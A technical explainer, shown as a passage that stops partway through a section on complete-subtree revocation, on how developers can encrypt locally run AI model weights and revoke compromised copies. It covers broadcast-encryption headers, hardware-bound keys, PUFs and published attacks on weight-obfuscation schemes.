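# Revoking compromised copies of AI models that run offline

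## What revocation can do when a model never connects

Revocation means taking back a permission after granting it. A bank revokes a stolen card by marking it invalid on its own computers, and the card stops working at the next shop whose terminal contacts the bank. A developer whose AI model runs on customers' own machines may not be able to revoke copies this way, because the machines hold everything needed to run the model and some never contact a server. Eventually a few copies end up with people who should not have them, and the developer would like to disable those copies without affecting the others.

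The valuable part of such a model is its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set by training. A comparatively small program uses the weights to compute an answer from a user's input, a step called inference. Local inference runs on the user's own machine and no longer requires special equipment. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, ran language models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, after cutting the software off from every network. The largest model took a median of 50 seconds to answer a question.

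Revocation is easy when the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor its use, block an account, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for cloud deployment partly because people cannot take back information they have shared, and the recipient can pass it on. The paper also grants that developers sometimes have to deploy a model outside the cloud, as with autonomous vehicles, which cannot count on a strong internet connection.

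### Model keys and device keys

Encryption restores part of the control that a developer gives up when a model runs locally. In symmetric encryption, one secret key scrambles and unscrambles a file. The developer can encrypt the weights of each release (one version of the model) once, send everyone the same file, and then decide who gets the key. Distributing the key is difficult, however. If every device held the same permanent key, one theft would expose every release, and the developer could not cut off one device without cutting off all of them. If the developer encrypted the weights separately for each device, every customer would need a different file of several gigabytes.

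Copy-protection engineers use two layers instead. The developer picks a fresh random model key K for the release and encrypts the weights W once under K. Each device holds one or more long-term secrets, its device keys, and the developer encrypts K, which is only a few bytes long, under a selection of these, L₁ to Lₘ. The file that goes out, the artefact, then has this form:

E(L₁, K), E(L₂, K), …, E(Lₘ, K) ‖ F(K, W)

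Everything to the left of the bars is the header. The program on a device finds an entry it can decrypt with one of its own keys, recovers K, and uses K to decrypt the weights.

*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002) describes this pattern for disc players, pay television and similar systems. F must be fast and should add no length, so combining the content with a stream cipher is enough. E can be an ordinary block cipher because it only encrypts short keys. To revoke a device, the developer omits from the next header every entry that the device could open. Every device outside the revoked set must still be able to recover the content, and the revoked devices must be unable to recover it even if they all pool their keys. An L may belong to one device or to a group, and well-chosen groups keep the header short.

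Some AI products already layer their keys, though mainly to stop copying. Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*, part of its Knox security platform documentation, describes an encrypted package that an app maker may publish openly, because the key that unlocks it is derived from a long-lived key inside a protected applet on the device. According to Samsung's *Securing ML models*, a server installs that long-lived key once, after the device passes an integrity check. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes something similar for personal computers and office workstations. A licensing server would encrypt the weight key to one machine's trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and secrets from the rest of the machine, so neither the file nor the licence would work elsewhere. Both schemes depend on the hardware keeping its keys secret.

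No published scheme appears to put a Naor-style revocation header on an AI model file. The construction works the same way whatever F encrypts, so applying it to model files looks straightforward, but it is less clear how much this would help.

### Cloned devices, extracted keys and leaked weights

People use "compromise" for at least three events, which leave the developer in very different positions.

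Someone may clone a device by copying its entire storage, including its secrets, onto another machine. The clone then has the same device keys as the original, so it can open any header entry that the original can. The developer can shut the clone out of the next release only by shutting out the original too. The original's owner, who may have done nothing wrong, then loses access and needs new device keys.

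Somebody may instead extract a device key and put it in a program that can unlock, on any computer, every release whose header admits that key. Naor and colleagues expected pirates to obtain keys through reverse engineering or sloppy manufacture, and to combine the keys of several devices in one decoder. Revocation suits this case best. Once the developer knows which keys the program contains and revokes all of them, the program cannot unlock the next release. But if the developer misses even one key, a pirate who has it can recover K from the new header and post K itself, which is short enough for a text message. Everyone who has the file can then decrypt that release.

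The decrypted weights may also leak. Unless special hardware hides them, they are in ordinary memory while the model runs. *Tessera* (2026) reports recovering 100% of the weights of three small neural networks from an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a computer for robots and other embedded uses, by reading its memory through a standard Linux interface. That interface normally requires administrator rights, which the owner of a device usually has. The three networks are tiny compared with a large language model, but a larger model's weights would not be much harder to copy from memory.

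Leaked weights run without a key, so revoking keys cannot stop them. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes how dishonest parties can go on running, reselling or embedding the model at full fidelity. To help developers find the source of a leak, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) proposes putting a different fingerprint, or identifying mark, into each licensee's weights, so that a leaked file identifies the licensee who leaked it. The developer can then revoke that licensee's device keys, so the leaker gets nothing new, though the leaked file still works as well as before. Naor and colleagues had already suggested combining fingerprinting with revocation for other copyrighted content.

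### Stopping, denying and lapsing

Developers also have different aims for revocation. The most ambitious is to stop a copy that somebody has already installed, which is feasible with a live connection. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system for adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model, whose owners keep them inside an enclave, a form of TEE. To revoke the adapters, the owner sends a signed request over an encrypted channel, so an enclave that is offline never receives it. When a request does arrive, the enclave's software checks the signature, erases the adapters, and returns a signed statement containing a revocation marker.

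Apple lets app makers encrypt the models inside their apps, and a device needs a connection only to fetch the key. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* explains how to encrypt the model while building the app. According to an answer in the Apple developer forum thread *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, the device fetches the key when the app loads the model, then stores it locally. In another thread, *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, an app maker reported that models in a released app had suddenly stopped loading because the server found no record of the key. This looks like a fault rather than a policy, but deliberately withholding keys would have the same effect, and only on copies that still need to fetch one.

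A more modest aim is to deny a compromised copy later releases, which the missing header entries do, although the release it already has keeps working. Naor and colleagues claim only that leaked keys become useless in future transmissions. *Protecting Cryptographic Keys*, a survey of such methods by Naor and Naor, likewise describes preventing stolen keys "from decrypting future content".

A pirate disc player that cannot open new films soon loses its appeal, but a model that translates well this year will translate equally well next year. The effect of denying new releases to a revoked copy therefore depends on how much each release improves on the last and how often releases come. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* mentions organisations that updated models weekly or monthly in their 2024 pilots. Denial would work well there, but poorly for a machine tool that gets a new model every three years.

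The developer can also make every copy stop working unless its licence is renewed. Shevlane names the time-limited licence key as a way to revoke access to local software, but expects it to be less secure than control through the cloud. Expiry affects legitimate and stolen copies alike, so the developer has to single out stolen copies when deciding which licences to renew. The renewal has to reach the device, so a legitimate copy on a device that is out of all contact will expire too.

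### The basic limit

A developer can deny a revoked copy later releases, but cryptography cannot make that denial stop a copy already installed. Suppose two identical machines each have the encrypted file, a key that opens it and the program that runs it, and both copies work. The developer then revokes one of them. Nothing new reaches either machine, so both run the same program on the same data and behave the same way. The unrevoked copy still runs, so the revoked one does too.

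The point also follows from how Naor and colleagues define a stateless receiver: a device whose maker sets its keys once and never updates them. What the device can decrypt depends only on the current message and its initial secrets. An old artefact doesn't change, so a device that could decrypt it before still can.

A developer can stop a copy that never connects only if something new reaches the machine, in practice the next artefact, or if the program already contains a rule that makes it stop. Such a rule could be an end date, a limit on uses, or a sensor that triggers erasure of the keys when somebody opens the case. It can respond only to what the device can detect locally. An end date applies to every copy, whether or not it is compromised. A tamper sensor can distinguish attacked devices from the rest, but only for the kinds of attack its designers foresaw, and it cannot take account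 of anything the developer learns later. The rule also needs hardware outside the holder's control, because someone with a bare key and an ordinary copy of the program can delete the check.

Relying on the next artefact works only if the holder wants it, and a thief who is content with the old model will never install the new one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that a device without a trusted source of time can use sequence numbers to reject packages older than the one it has, but cannot detect that somebody is withholding newer ones.

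### Which channels still work offline

"Offline" covers a range of situations, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis sort deployments into five regimes.

| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How a new artefact can arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Persistent broadband | In the cloud, or partly there | Continuously, under the provider's management |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy favours local computing | Locally, with the cloud as fallback | Through frequent synchronisation |
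| C2, offline-capable | Works offline and synchronises periodically | Locally | In scheduled windows |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection | Locally | As signed files over controlled channels or media, including approved one-way links |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | Locally, with everything loaded beforehand | By controlled manual transfer, for instance on removable media |

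They present the taxonomy as their own proposal, and both work for a firm that sells software in this field. It is still a convenient way to see what remains possible without a network. The scale does not strictly measure connectivity, since C0 and C1 may have the same connection and differ only in where the model runs. At C4, data gets in only if a person carries it, so a data diode, which is a permanently installed one-way link, counts as C3.

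Even at C4, a new artefact can reach the device. Header revocation needs no reply from the device, because the list of permitted keys is inside the file and a revoked device has no matching key. The file can therefore arrive through a data diode or on a USB stick as well as over broadband. The channel need not be secret, since the file is useless without K. A developer who wanted proof of erasure, as in the enclave system for adapters, would need a way for the device to reply.

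Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compare what can be sent to a disconnected device and rate full weights as only marginally suitable for an air gap because each transfer runs to gigabytes. They prefer "knowledge packs", bundles of documents that the model consults, partly because an operator can withdraw packs individually but can only roll weights back to an earlier version. Revocation in their sense applies to content or a publisher's signing key and does not shut out particular devices.

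A developer could make updates smaller by sending only the weights that have changed. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* puts minor updates at 2–5% of the weights and the bandwidth saving at 95–98%, a figure that seems to leave out the space needed to record where each changed weight belongs. If the developer encrypted the changes under a new model key, revoked devices could not apply them, though they would lose little by missing a minor update.

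### Two meanings of "cannot receive updates"

A claim that a device "cannot receive updates" may mean that nothing new ever arrives. This is true of a sealed instrument and of any copy whose holder keeps it away from new files. The basic limit then applies in full, because the developer wrote the header of the device's only artefact before the compromise and can affect the device afterwards only through rules already on it.

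"Never connects" may also mean that the device's keys never change while new artefacts still come in by disc, USB stick or diode. Such a device is a stateless receiver, even at C4, provided that somebody carries files to it. Naor and colleagues describe disc players this way. A player keeps no record of earlier discs and typically has no contact with the world except through the disc, so each disc must carry the current state of revocation. The developer can exclude any chosen set of such devices from each new release.

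Fixed keys rule out one important family of methods, those that replace keys over time. Naor and Naor contrast the stateless case with the logical key hierarchy, which replaces the remaining members' keys each time a member leaves and so suits groups whose members are always connected. A device that was offline for months would miss the replacements and be locked out along with the stolen ones. According to Naor and colleagues, a connected scheme can in principle be adapted to stateless devices, but every transmission may then have to include the entire history of revocations.

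## Encrypting a model file for particular devices

A device that never connects to a network has to open each new model file using secrets it already holds. How well a developer can later block that device depends on where it keeps those secrets and how hard they are to move to another machine. In most published schemes, the developer encrypts the weights, encrypts the key and sends the file, and the device recovers the key and loads the weights. The schemes differ mainly in how the device recovers the key.

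### Locking the file

A model file holds the weights as tensors, large tables of numbers. A medium-sized language model has a few hundred of them. Many developers publish models in Safetensors, a format introduced by the company Hugging Face. A Safetensors file opens with a plain-text index giving each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, and the numbers follow. Inference software reads the index and loads only the tensors it needs. If the developer encrypted the whole file, the software would have to decrypt all of it before loading anything.

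*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors to encrypt the tensors while leaving the index readable. One of the paper's test models was Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights in 399 tensors. To encrypt the model file, the developer's software generates a random key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also produces an authentication tag, a short value that stops matching if anyone changes the encrypted data. The software then encrypts, or "wraps", all 399 tensor keys under one master key. The wrapped keys and the tags go into the index, which the developer signs so that a loader can detect tampering.

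The master key serves as the model key K, since anyone who has it can decrypt the whole release. The tensor keys add a layer beneath it, so a program can decrypt one tensor without decrypting the others. This layer takes up about 0.25 KB per tensor, or 99 KB for Qwen3-8B, whose weights total roughly 16 GB. Its size does not depend on the number of customers, because every customer receives the same wrapped tensor keys.

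Zhu and colleagues call the whole index a header, but it only shows where to look for the master key and has no entries that hold K for permitted devices.

The index also contains a two-part access policy. The loader on the customer's machine checks the local part, which might require a certain device identifier. A key service checks the remote part before it releases the master key. Because the signature covers the policy, a customer cannot loosen the rules in the file without invalidating the signature.

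A developer can encrypt only some of a model's tensors. Encrypting a random tenth of Qwen3-8B's tensors added about 5% to the time it took to save the file, compared with 56–60% for encrypting all of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts, but their experiment measured time and memory, not what a thief could do with the unencrypted tensors.

### Recovering the key and loading the weights

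The encrypted file can be distributed by any route, including a public download site. On the customer's machine, the loader fetches the key for checking the signature, verifies the index, evaluates the local policy, and then fetches the master key. It unwraps each tensor key as needed, decrypts the tensor, and keeps the decrypted tensor in memory for reuse.

Loading Qwen3-8B through NumPy, a common numerical library, took 24 seconds encrypted and 10 seconds unencrypted. Decryption accounts for little of the difference. It took 0.055 of the 0.405 seconds needed to load one tensor of about 300 MiB, and nearly all the rest went to copying data between buffers and converting it for Python. Strong encryption therefore need not slow loading much, and it adds nothing to the time per answer once the weights are in memory.

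An offline machine can't decrypt the weights if it has to fetch the master key over a network. The index can point to a local file, a web address, or a key broker service, which is a server that releases keys to machines meeting its conditions. If the index points to a key broker, the loader sends the broker the index and some measurements of the machine, and the broker checks both before returning the key. Loading can fail even earlier on an offline machine if the key for checking the signature is also on a server.

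If customers' devices are online, a developer can revoke a stolen copy by having the service refuse its next request for the decryption key. A local key file lets the model run offline, but the developer can no longer revoke access this way.

The assumptions behind the format also fit local storage poorly. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model file but not the keys, and they leave key distribution out of scope. On an offline machine, the key file may be stored next to the model, and the most likely attacker may be the machine's owner. The local policy offers little protection because its signature prevents the owner from editing the rules but not from running a different loader that ignores them.

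The index has room for more signed entries, so a developer could add copies of K, each encrypted under a different device key, and make the index a revocation header in Naor's sense. The device would then need no server, but it would still have to keep its device key somewhere that a copy of the disk does not include.

### Licences bound to one chip

The licensing scheme in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* uses a TEE for this purpose. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. When a customer registers a machine, its TEE produces an attestation report, a signed statement about the hardware. The developer's licensing server checks the signature against certificates from the TEE's manufacturer to confirm that the private key is held in real hardware and not in a program imitating it. The server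 then encrypts the weight key with the TEE's public key and returns it in a licence token.

Only registration requires a two-way exchange between the machine and the developer. The report and the token are both small, so someone could in principle carry them in and out of an air-gapped site on removable media. The developer can then encrypt the key of any later release with the same public key and ship it inside the artefact. The developer can revoke a machine by leaving it out of a release, provided that each release has a fresh model key. If the token instead contained one permanent key for all releases, the machine could always open them.

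The proposal treats several kinds of hardware as interchangeable, including Intel's SGX, Arm's TrustZone and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most recent PCs. They are roughly comparable for storing a key, but a TPM cannot run a language model. Once it has released the weight key, ordinary software has to decrypt the weights into ordinary memory. The proposal passes the decrypted weights to the inference program without writing them to disk. This protects them from someone who copies the disk, but the machine's owner can still read them from memory.

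*Tessera*, which demonstrated this kind of read on a Jetson board, also proposes a way to prevent it. On many small computers, the main processor and the AI accelerator share memory, so the operating system can access decrypted weights waiting for the accelerator. The proposed chip would keep the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypt them 64 bytes at a time as they move into the accelerator's internal memory.

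The chip's maker gives each chip an RSA key pair, a common kind of public-key pair, and fuses the private key into the silicon, where only a secure enclave can use it. The developer encrypts the weights under a model key K and sends this small package with them:

B = RSA(pk, K ‖ H)

Here pk is the chip's public key and H is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the approved app's certificate. The enclave opens B, checks that the app requesting the model matches H, and passes K directly to the decryption circuit over wires that the main processor cannot read. A thief who takes B to another chip cannot open it, and the enclave refuses any other app on the same chip.

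B does the same job as a header entry E(L, K), but the developer needs only each device's public key, never its private key. A developer could put a B for every permitted chip into one artefact. Each B would take 256 bytes with 2,048-bit keys, so the total would be large for a large fleet.

Decryption should add little delay because the circuit prepares the bits it needs while the memory is still fetching the encrypted data. On three test machines, preparing those bits for 64 bytes took 4 to 17 nanoseconds and a memory access took 39 to 72, so the bits should be ready before the data arrives. *Tessera* projects about 98% of the memory's normal speed, but that figure is an idealised upper bound from a model. Nobody has built the chip, and the decryption timings come from software on existing processors.

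The design also doesn't specify how one encrypted file could be distributed to thousands of machines. The encryption of each 64-byte piece depends on its physical address in memory, which stops an attacker from shuffling pieces around, but the developer cannot know where each machine will place the file. Either every machine would have to load the weights at agreed addresses, or some trusted component would have to re-encrypt them on arrival.

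The design has no integrity check either, so someone who can write to the memory could alter the weights without being detected. *Tessera* ranks this as the most important gap to close before production. The paper also excludes attackers who open the chip or disturb its power supply, and tampering by the manufacturer. The last exclusion matters because, if the manufacturer generates the key pairs outside the chips and keeps a record, one leak of that record from the factory could expose a whole product line. The developer could then contain the leak only by revoking every chip on the list.

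### Keys from differences between chips

Someone with enough equipment might find a key stored in a chip's fuses. A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets the device derive a key when it needs one instead of storing it. Tiny manufacturing differences in the circuits make each chip produce its own pattern of bits, the response, when given the same electrical input, the challenge. The device derives the key from this response.

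*Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proposed using such keys for model files. The provider encrypts the model with a key derived from one device's response to a challenge, then sends the encrypted model and the challenge. The device answers the challenge again to recover the key. Temperature and voltage disturb the response, so the scheme also stores helper data, extra bits that let an error-correcting code recover the exact key from a slightly wrong response.

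This scheme encrypts a separate copy of the model for each device, which is practical only if the model is small. If the physical unclonable function (PUF) instead supplied a device key that decrypted the shared model key K, every device could receive the same encrypted weights.

If a device's PUF accepts many challenges, the developer could record several responses at registration and use a new challenge for each release, so that a key stolen from one release would not decrypt the next. This helps only against a thief who has lost access to the device, because one who still has it can give it the new challenge.

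Pan and colleagues' scheme uses a dedicated circuit that most devices already in use lack. In *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, Li and Merchant (2026) reviewed 37 designs for "software PUFs", which get the same kind of fingerprint from ordinary components by changing only the software. They judged the designs partly by how quickly a device could recover a model's key.

| Source of the fingerprint | Time to respond | Fit for protecting a model |
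|---|---|---|
| Values that SRAM, a fast on-chip memory, takes when power comes on | Milliseconds to seconds | Suits recovering a key at start-up, but software cannot normally repeat the reading later |
| Cells of main memory that lose their data when refreshed too rarely | About 1–6 minutes | Suits one-time set-up, and would otherwise lengthen every load |
| Errors when software reads main memory faster than its rated speed | About 3–90 milliseconds | The most practical while the device is running, if the platform lets software set the timing |
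| Errors in flash storage after repeated writing | Minutes | Slow, and the writing wears out the storage |
| Errors in processors and other circuits under stress | Microseconds | Nobody has shown it on an unmodified commercial processor |
| Motion sensors, read while the user shakes the device | Seconds | Unsuitable, since it depends on movement and allows few challenges |

With a good PUF, two chips give responses that differ in about half their bits, while repeated readings from one chip barely differ. For one design in the review, which uses errors in a processor's cache, responses differed in 49% of their bits between devices and at most 6% within one device. Li and Merchant caution that the studies used different conditions, so such figures are only a rough guide to which design is better.

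Two weaknesses matter for model files. The first is that error correction uses up some of the fingerprint's randomness, and the helper data may reveal part of the key. Li and Merchant found few studies that measured either effect. The second is that low-level software runs the measurement, so an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to trigger the PUF at will, record its responses and replay them. The owner of a device often has that control, so a software PUF makes it hard to use a stolen disk elsewhere but does much less to stop the owner.

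### What a thief gets by copying

The schemes differ more in what they leave for a thief than their descriptions suggest. The table covers the case where the thief has only the item named and wants to run the model on a different machine.

| Scheme | The artefact | The licence or its equivalent | The whole disk | The device key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master key in a local file (Zhu and colleagues) | The index, but no weights | The licence is the master key, which opens the release | A working copy | There is no separate device key |
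| Master key from a key service (Zhu and colleagues) | The index, but no weights | Possibly the master key, if the service accepts a stolen login | The same, unless the service checks the hardware | There is no separate device key |
| Licence bound to a TEE (*Separating Intelligence from Inference*) | No weights | Nothing usable | Nothing usable | Every model key sent to that machine |
| Key fused into the chip (*Tessera*) | No weights | Nothing usable | Nothing usable | Every model key sent to that chip |
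| Key from a PUF (Pan and colleagues) | No weights | The challenge and helper data, which may hint at the key | The same hints | Whatever the developer encrypted under that response |

Copying a disk is the easiest way to make a clone, and binding the key to hardware largely stops the copy from working. The protection can fail if the software writes decrypted weights to the disk, for example when the operating system runs short of memory and moves some of its contents to storage. Virtual machines often have an emulated TPM that keeps its secrets in an ordinary file, so a copy of the virtual machine includes the "hardware" key. A licensing server that checks the manufacturer's certificates should refuse to register an emulated TPM.

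A thief who extracts a device key can use it on other machines. The developer can revoke the key, but must then give one legitimate customer a replacement. Hardware binding complements revocation by making compromised keys rarer, which keeps the list of devices to exclude short.

Binding can also lock out honest customers. If the security chip fails, they can no longer decrypt the files on the disk, and a backup does not help because it needs the same chip. A connected customer can register a replacement in minutes. An air-gapped site has to wait for someone to bring a new token or artefact, so an operator who cannot tolerate the interruption would want to register a spare machine in advance. The developer should probably revoke the broken machine's key, since it cannot easily tell whether the machine really failed or the customer reported it dead and sold it.

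### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

A chip like the one in *Tessera* would protect the weights while the model runs, but developers have to work with existing hardware. The TEEs in ordinary devices have too little memory and computing power to run a whole language model. Researchers have therefore tried having the TEE perform the light steps, disguise the weights, and hand the heavy matrix multiplications to an unprotected graphics processor (GPU).

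Let X be the input to one layer and W its secret weights. The TEE gives the GPU a disguised matrix W′ in place of W. If W′ = W + R, where R is a random matrix that only the TEE knows, the GPU returns

XW′ = XW + XR

and the TEE subtracts XR to get the answer. A fully random R hides W well, but calculating XR takes the TEE as much work as calculating XW would have, so the GPU has saved it nothing. Practical schemes use disguises that are cheap to undo, such as reordering or rescaling the columns of W, or adding a matrix that consists mostly of zeros. A cheap disguise leaves more of the original structure in place, and whether it leaves too much is a question for experiment.

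*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) tested five of these schemes on four language models and seven datasets. Its attack defeated all five and recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. The stolen models performed about as well as if they had been unprotected. The paper also proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak, which by the paper's own measure resisted the attack 6.5 times better than the best earlier scheme. On a real Intel TEE, ArrowCloak cut total overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with keeping the whole model inside the TEE.

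ArrowCloak's advantage lasted about a year. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ArrowCloak, four earlier schemes and a combination of their techniques. The protected models had between 86 million and 1.5 billion weights, and their tasks included judging the sentiment of sentences and classifying images. The attacker's rebuilt models averaged about 90% accuracy under every scheme (90.3% under ArrowCloak), compared with 91% for an attacker with full access to the weights and 63% for one without the disguised weights.

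The attacker had some help in these experiments. Each protected model was a fine-tuned version of a public model that the attacker could identify, and the attacker also had a small amount of data for the task, typically under 1% of the original training set. Many commercial models that run on customers' devices are probably also fine-tuned from public ones, because that is much cheaper than training a new model. The results are weaker evidence about a model that a developer trained from scratch and whose related models are all secret. The largest model tested was also small by current standards.

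Zhou and colleagues then designed another disguise that reduced the average accuracy of the rebuilt models to 62%, no better than an attacker could do without the weights. They tested it only against their existing attack, which they did not adapt to the new defence, and they do not claim it is secure in general. What happened to ArrowCloak is a good reason to share their caution.

They also warn that changing the disguise more often can weaken it, because the attacker then sees several versions of the same weights. Fresh keys are useful when the developer sends a new release to a changed list of devices, but they may not help hide one fixed set of weights from the machine's owner.

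Their prototype was also slow. It took about 900 milliseconds to run one block of BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights. The GPU's calculations took about 5 of those milliseconds, and disguising the data, moving it and undoing the disguise took the rest. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so a polished implementation would surely be faster. GPUs with their own TEE would not need the disguise. Nvidia's H100 for data centres has a TEE mode, but according to Zhou and colleagues, many ordinary devices still lack GPUs with a TEE.

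### Models without a lock

The experiments on disguised weights concern developers who tried hard to protect their models, whereas *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examines what Apple ships by default. The researchers collected 1,137 model files and related data files from Apple's operating systems. The models do small jobs such as filtering spam messages, predicting when a battery will finish charging and ranking suggestions.

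The learned weights were readable without decryption in 368 of the 1,137 files. The readable weight files totaled about 370 MiB, or 177 MiB under a stricter test for what counts as weights. These models are part of Apple's own systems, and the study did not test the encryption that Apple offers to app makers. Its count therefore shows how often Apple leaves such models unencrypted, but doesn't measure how well Apple's encryption works. It may be quite reasonable to leave a battery predictor unencrypted.

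Agyemang and colleagues also tested whether anyone could change a model in place, using a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1 from which they had removed Apple's restrictions (jailbreaking). They changed 16 bytes in the weights of a model that predicts whom the user will contact or interact with. This altered the model's answer for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie for the eighth. They saw no check of the weights while the system was running. Apple's system checks a seal over its files when the device starts but does not check each file again when a program uses it, and jailbreaking had let the researchers suspend the seal.

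Apple's view of this finding is unknown, because the researchers did not report it to the company. They did report a crash, a leak of internal build labels and a leak of internal storage paths. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports, saying that none of the issues crossed a security boundary.

An attacker who already controls the whole device can do worse things than edit a spam filter, but editing can also undermine a developer's offline controls. Licensee fingerprints are patterns in the weights, and some proposed locks also work by altering the weights, so a holder who can change the file freely can try to damage either. The authentication tags and signature in a CryptoTensors file would expose a change to the encrypted file before the model loads. They do not protect the decrypted weights in memory, and a holder who has saved those weights can edit them freely.

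### When the weights are out

A header in a later release has no effect on decrypted weights that have already leaked. It also has no effect on the rebuilt models in the study by Zhou and colleagues, which are not the developer's files and never had a header.

Revocation coverage can therefore be far lower when weights leak than when keys are cloned. Suppose a thief takes the weights from one device and passes them to a thousand people. The developer identifies the device and revokes its key. The next release then shuts out only one of the 1,001 compromised copies, a revocation coverage of about 0.1%. If the thief had instead cloned the device a thousand times, keys included, and every clone needed those keys to open new releases, the same revocation would have shut out all 1,001.

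Even so, once the developer revokes the leaking device, the thief can get the next release only by extracting the weights from another device that has not been revoked. On a board like the Jetson, with the weights in ordinary memory, this might take an afternoon. On hardware that keeps the weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator, it could be expensive enough to discourage most thieves. How far the developer can rely on revocation therefore depends a good deal on the customers' hardware.

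## Complete-subtree revocation

Attackers sometimes extract a key even from good hardware. The developer then has to write the next header so that every device except the compromised one can use it. A year later, the header may have to exclude forty devices. The keys inside the devices never change, so the developer has to choose them before knowing which devices will need revoking.

*Broadcast Encryption* (Fiat and Naor, 1994) was the first formal treatment of this problem. It describes a centre that gives users keys when they join and later sends something, such as the key to a video clip, to a changing subset of them. It begins with two obvious solutions, both of which are impractical.

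### One key per device, or one key per group

The developer can give every device its own key and wrap the model key K separately for each permitted device. Each device stores only one key, but the header needs N − r entries, where N is the number of devices and r the number revoked. A developer with a million devices would ship about a million entries with every release, even if none were revoked. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* wraps keys this way in its licences. The method works well when each machine receives its own small token, but less well when one file has to serve every machine.

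Alternatively, the developer can create a key for every possible group of devices and give each device the keys of all the groups it belongs to. The header then needs only one entry, encrypted under the key of the group that contains exactly the permitted devices. But each device belongs to half of all possible groups, so with N devices, each must store 2^(N−1) keys. With eight devices, each stores 128 keys. With 300, each would have to store about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

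Fiat and Naor sought a compromise by assuming a limit on how many users would conspire. Their simplest scheme protects against one dishonest user acting alone. The developer makes a key for each device, then gives every device all of these keys except its own. To revoke device 2, the developer encrypts the release under device 2's key, which every other device has. To revoke devices 2 and 5 together, the developer combines their two keys into one and encrypts the release under that. Each of the two devices lacks its own key, so neither can make the combined key alone. If their owners share keys, however, they can make it and open the release.

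Fiat and Naor's more general schemes stay secure against any coalition of up to k users, but the developer has to fix k when making the devices, and both the stored keys and the header grow with k. A developer shipping a model to machines that will run for ten years can hardly know how many of them thieves will eventually open.

### Covering the permitted devices

Naor and colleagues removed the need to guess. Their subset-cover framework, first published in 2001, works with a moderate number of groups that the developer fixes in advance:

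1. Before shipping any device, the developer defines groups S₁ to S_w and creates a long-lived key for each, L₁ to L_w. Every device can obtain the keys of the groups it belongs to, and no others.
2. For each release, the developer picks some of these groups so that together they contain every permitted device and no revoked one. This selection is the cover.
3. The developer draws a fresh model key K and wraps it once under the key of each group in the cover.

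If the cover consists of groups a, b and c, the artefact is

a, b, c, E(L_a, K), E(L_b, K), E(L_c, K) ‖ F(K, W)

A device uses the group names at the front to find which entry to open. Both obvious solutions fit this description. One predefines a group for each single device, and the other predefines every possible group. A better scheme needs a collection of groups in between, and Naor and colleagues judge the result by the length of the header, the number of secrets each device stores and the work of opening a file.

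The cover must also be exact. Naor and colleagues compare their method with CPRM, a copy-protection system for recordable DVDs and memory cards in which devices share keys drawn from a table. In CPRM, revoking some devices could, with low probability, retire every key held by a device that had not been revoked, which would then stop working. This probability grew with the number of revocations.

### Why pooling keys does not help

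A subset-cover scheme is secure if its group keys meet one condition, which Naor and colleagues call key-indistinguishability. For any group, an attacker who has all the secrets of every device outside it must be able to tell the group's real key from a random string of the same length only negligibly better than by guessing.

The simplest way to meet this requirement is to draw every group key at random, independently of the others. The secrets outside a group then carry no information about the group's key. Revoked devices gain nothing by pooling their secrets, however many there are, because a header uses only the keys of groups that contain no revoked device, and none of them has any of those keys. In Fiat and Naor's simplest scheme, two revoked devices could succeed by pooling because each held the key that was supposed to exclude the other.

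Naor and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient if the two ciphers E and F are sound. In their proof, the attacker can take over devices one at a time, choose each device after seeing earlier encrypted releases, and feed bogus files to intact devices to see how they respond. The developer then revokes every device the attacker has taken over, and the attacker tries to distinguish the next release from an encryption of random data.

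The proof replaces the header entries one by one with wrapped random strings. After the last replacement, the header contains nothing about K, so the attacker faces F alone. An attacker who behaved differently after one of the replacements would have found a way to break E or to recognise a group key. For independent keys, this gives

δ ≤ ε₁ + 2mw·ε₂

where δ is the attacker's advantage against the whole scheme, ε₁ and ε₂ are the best possible advantages against F and E, m is the largest number of header entries and w the number of groups. In the tree scheme described next, with a million devices and a thousand revoked, 2mw comes to about 42 billion, or 2^35. A cipher with 128-bit keys can absorb a loss of that size, whereas a 56-bit one could not. E must also resist a more patient attacker than F, since group keys last for the life of the devices and K protects only one release.

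### Devices as leaves of a tree

In the complete-subtree scheme, the developer places the devices at the leaves of a binary tree and treats every node as a group containing all the devices at or below it. If the number of devices, N, is a power of two, the tree has 2N − 1 nodes, each with its own random key. Each device stores the keys of the nodes on the path from the root to its leaf.

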